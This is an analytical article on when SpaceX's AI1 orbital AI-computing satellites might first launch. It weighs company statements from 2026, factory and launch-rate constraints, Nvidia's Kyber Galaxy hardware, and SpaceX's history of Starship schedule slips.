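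Turyshev expects orbital computing to make sense early on for data that is already in space. A satellite that photographs the Earth could have its images analyzed in orbit and send down only the results, which saves scarce radio capacity. Customers might pay well above ground prices for that, so it could be a good first market for AI1, though probably one far too small to use a gigawatt of computing capacity.

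## When the first AI1 satellites are due to fly

SpaceX aims to launch its first AI1 satellites in the last quarter of 2027 and many more in 2028. The first few would only test the design, and one rocket could carry them all. Starship has already put much heavier loads into orbit, so the date now depends mostly on when SpaceX finishes the satellite. If AI1 is delayed about as much as SpaceX's other recent projects, it will first fly in 2028.

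### What investors heard in June

On June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading, Sriram reported for Reuters that company executives were aiming to launch initial demonstrations of orbital AI computing by late 2027. The information came from two people who had attended investor presentations, both at a Goldman Sachs meeting and one at another meeting as well. SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

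Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, took part in both presentations. According to the two sources, they described the first satellites as demonstrators that would show the technology works before any wider commercial rollout.

SpaceX gives a later date in its S-1, where it expects "to begin deploying our orbital AI compute satellites as early as 2028," without distinguishing demonstrations from commercial service. Both dates could be right if SpaceX flies a test in late 2027 and starts service in 2028 or later. One of Sriram's sources thought the filing's date gave management room for delays in Starship or satellite manufacturing. That makes sense, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

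SpaceX also warns in the S-1 that its orbital computing plans involve "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Report Says SpaceX Plans to Launch Space Data Center Test*. Companies routinely include many such warnings, but this one is accurate, since SpaceX has never run a rack of AI chips in orbit.

Sriram's story does not say how many demonstrators SpaceX would launch or on which flight, and it does not say that a gigawatt-scale service would begin in 2027. Musk had come close to saying that a day earlier, in the June 8 video, when he gave the end of 2027 as the target for launching satellites at a rate of one gigawatt a year. The two plans are hard to reconcile, because a company still checking whether its satellite worked would be unwise to launch 23 a day. Shotwell and Johnsen's version is more believable and closer to what SpaceX has said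 since.

Gizmodo pointed out that companies about to sell shares tend to make optimistic forecasts. It cited the ride-hailing company Lyft, which said in its 2019 prospectus that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within ten years, then sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021. SpaceX has kept to its 2027 date since its share sale, though it still has a reason to sound optimistic because forecasts can affect its share price.

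### What SpaceX has said since

Musk gave the most specific date in an August 24 post on X. He wrote that SpaceX and Nvidia had designed a version of the Vera Rubin rack "for launch to orbit in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028," according to the text quoted by OODAloop. He also described the design as simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter than a traditional rack, according to KOCPC, a technology site that embedded the post.

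The post narrowed "late 2027" to October through December. It also seems to have moved the larger rollout back from the end of 2027 to sometime in 2028. Musk did not say how many satellites would count as significant scale.

Johnsen repeated the 2027 date at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). SpaceX also aims to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centers on the ground by 2027. One AI1 would add 120 kilowatts, less than 1/40,000 of that, so the first satellites would make no practical difference to the company's computing capacity.

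*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) covers the October 20 earnings report in detail but gives no launch date for AI1. On that day's call, Johnsen told analysts that capital spending would rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 and $40 billion in the fourth (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Those figures cover the whole company, but they suggest that a shortage of money won't delay the demonstration. A Starship that never returned would cost roughly $97 million, and the chips for each AI1 perhaps $3 million. Developing the satellite will cost far more than either, but still little compared with a quarter's capital spending.

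On December 1, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer for the satellites, together with the product line it belongs to, NVIDIA Space Computing (NVIDIA, 2026). *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the main details from *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). Kyber Galaxy has 72 Rubin processors, like the version for data centers on the ground, but takes up a third of the space, which should make it easier to fold AI1 to fit inside Ship. It also tolerates more radiation and can recover when a stray particle flips a bit in a chip.

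Two December 2026 reports repeat the 2027 launch date but don't specify a quarter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) describes the system as still in development. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, December 6, 2026) names Starship as the rocket.

| Date in 2026 | Who | First launch | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
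| June 1 | S-1 | "as early as 2028" | not separated from the first launch |
| June 8 | Musk, in the video | no separate date | 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 |
| June 9 | Shotwell and Johnsen, through Reuters | late 2027 | later, no date |
| August 24 | Musk, on X | fourth quarter of 2027 | 2028 |
| September 10 | Johnsen | 2027 | 2028 |
| December 1 to 6 | Reports on Kyber Galaxy | 2027 | no date |

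A news aggregator also carried a report that SpaceX would launch two prototypes in early 2027. The report is probably wrong, because it doesn't fit Musk's August post and closely resembles Google's plan to launch two prototype satellites for Project Suncatcher by early 2027. Someone may have mixed up the two companies.

### The Gigasat factory

SpaceX plans to build AI1 at a new factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, a town near Austin where it already makes Starlink dishes. According to Quartz, the company owns or has contracted for more than 1,000 acres there (about 4 square kilometers) and says the site could eventually hold more than 11 million square feet of manufacturing space (about a million square meters), slightly more than Tesla's car factory in Austin. That is the site's potential capacity, so the first production lines may need much less space.

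TechSpot reported in June that SpaceX wants its Gigasat factory to support roughly a gigawatt of satellites a year by late 2027. With the June design, that means 8,300 AI1s a year. SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlinks in 2025, each with around a third of AI1's expected mass, so Gigasat would have to produce eight to ten times that tonnage each year.

Building 23 satellites a day would take almost 14,000 square meters of solar panels daily, enough to cover about two soccer fields. It would also take about 1,650 Nvidia Rubin processors a day, or 600,000 a year. Nvidia's other customers want those chips too, so SpaceX could finish its factory and still be short of parts.

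Late 2027 looks too early for that kind of volume. Tesla took about 21 months from breaking ground in Austin to delivering the factory's first cars, and many more months to reach high volume. If Gigasat took 21 months from June 2026, its first satellites would come out in March 2028. SpaceX may have had a head start on the building, but it has to make a product nobody has mass-produced.

None of this needs to delay the demonstration, because SpaceX can assemble one or two satellites by hand, in Bastrop or at its Starlink factory in Washington state, long before the production lines are ready.

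### Why one launch is much easier than a rollout

A demonstration needs one or two working satellites and one successful launch. SpaceX doesn't have to recover either Starship stage or fly often. At one launch every 33 days, the gap planned between Flights 15 and 16, it would have 11 launch opportunities in 2027.

The choice of orbit is more awkward, because Starship may not have an approved southward path from Florida by late 2027. In that case, SpaceX has at least two other options:

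- **Test AI1 in a less tilted orbit.** Starship could reach one from Texas. The satellite would have to run on batteries or shut down its computers whenever it was in shadow. SpaceX could still test the chips, radiator and laser links.
- **Use a Falcon 9.** It already flies to sun-synchronous orbits from California and could easily lift a two-tonne satellite. But its nose cone is only a little over half as wide as Ship, and a satellite that SpaceX has designed for Starship may not fold small enough.

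Even one AI1 satellite would be difficult to build. Michigan Public quotes Olivier de Weck, who teaches astronautics at MIT, as saying that the International Space Station's solar panels generate about 100 kilowatts on average. AI1's computers alone would use more than that, on a satellite with about half a percent of the station's mass. The satellite's solar panels have to unfold to a span of 70 meters, and its pumps have to move coolant through the radiator without leaking. A failure in either would probably end the test.

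De Weck was discussing a much larger project, a 100-megawatt orbital data center. He thought it was feasible, "but not next year and certainly not in three years," which from April 2026 means 2029 or later. SpaceX would avoid assembling one enormous structure by spreading the computers over about 830 AI1s. Launching them would take 14 to 18 full Starship loads. If Musk's "significant scale in 2028" means something like 100 megawatts, Starship would have to launch much more often than it does today, and SpaceX would probably need a way to reach the dawn-dusk orbit.

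For a rollout, satellite production and Starship's launch rate have to rise together. Suppose Gigasat reached a gigawatt a year while Starship had only one flight a month to spare for AI1. The factory would make almost 700 satellites a month, but the rocket could carry only 46 to 58. More than 90 percent would go into storage. Each month's stored satellites would contain about $2 billion of chips, which would lose value as Nvidia released better ones. SpaceX would do better to use those chips on the ground. If SpaceX had plenty of rockets but few AI1 satellites, Starship could carry Starlinks instead. SpaceX therefore has good reason to hold back production until it knows how often it can launch.

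The schedule also leaves little time to learn from the demonstration. If AI1 launched in December 2027, its electric thrusters would probably need weeks to raise it to 600 km. Two satellites would carry 144 Rubin processors. At the failure rate Forethought assumes, about 9 percent a year, only about three would fail in the first three months, which is too few to tell whether chips last as long in orbit as they do on the ground. To reach significant scale in 2028, SpaceX would have to start mass production before it knew, and might have to change the design after building hundreds of satellites.

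Starlink took longer. SpaceX launched two prototypes in February 2018, changed the design considerably, launched the first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019, and opened the service to the public in late 2020. At the same pace, an AI1 demonstration in December 2027 would lead to a first full batch in early 2029 and a service in the second half of 2030. SpaceX has much more experience now, so it should be able to move faster. But Starlink launched on Falcon 9, which was already flying about 20 times a year.

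### SpaceX's record with Starship dates

Reuters noted in June that Starship was years behind Musk's original targets and had not shown the rapid reuse that a large rollout needs. Six months later, SpaceX has put Starship into orbit twice and caught a Ship, but it still hasn't flown one again. These are some of the company's forecasts for the rocket and its payloads:

| When SpaceX made it | Forecast | What happened |
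|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Cargo ships land on Mars in 2022 | No Starship has gone beyond low Earth orbit |
| September 2019 | Orbit within six months | September 2026, six and a half years late |
| 2022 | Starship launches full-size second-generation Starlinks in 2023 | SpaceX built a smaller version for Falcon 9 |
| May 2025 | V3 first flies by the end of 2025 | May 2026, five months late |
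| July 2025 | First Starlink V3 launches in the first half of 2026 | July 2026 on a test flight, September in orbit |
| June 2026 | Starship delivers its first payload to orbit in the second half of 2026 | September 2026, on time |

The early forecasts were off by years, and the recent ones by months. This is partly because SpaceX made the later forecasts closer to the event, but the rocket has also changed. In 2019 SpaceX had flown only a short, single-engine test vehicle, and it now has a rocket that reaches orbit.

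The 2022 forecast is the closest parallel to AI1, since SpaceX had designed a satellite that only Starship could launch and Starship wasn't ready. With AI1, Starship may well be ready before the satellite is.

Michael Monaghan, a portfolio manager at Founder ETFs who was not at the investor meetings, gave Reuters a reason to expect better this time. He said many of Musk's late projects were open-ended problems, whereas orbital data centers are difficult but have "some bounds." That distinction is fair for a demonstration, because engineers can calculate how much heat a radiator sheds and test the chips in a vacuum chamber, and the satellite doesn't need any new physics. The argument is weaker for the rollout, which depends on flying a heat shield repeatedly with little repair, the kind of open-ended problem that made the earlier projects late.

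Musk argues that Starlink has already supplied most of the technology. Griessel reports that at an event in March, Musk answered doubts about radiators by pointing to the company's 10,000 satellites as proof that it "knows how to do heat rejection in space." Those satellites are good evidence that SpaceX can build reliable spacecraft in quantity, but weaker evidence that it can cool AI1, because a current Starlink has an estimated 28 kilowatts of solar power and AI1 would have 150 or more.

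The two 2025 forecasts give a rough idea of how late AI1 might be. SpaceX expected to fly V3 within seven months and took about 12, or 1.7 times as long. It expected to launch the first Starlink V3 within a year, and took about 1.3 times as long to put one into orbit. When Musk wrote the August post, the end of 2027 was 16 months away. If AI1 slips by the same factors, it will first launch between about May and December 2028. Two forecasts are a very small sample, and a launch in 2027 is still quite possible, but the cautious date in the S-1 looks more likely than the one SpaceX has given since.
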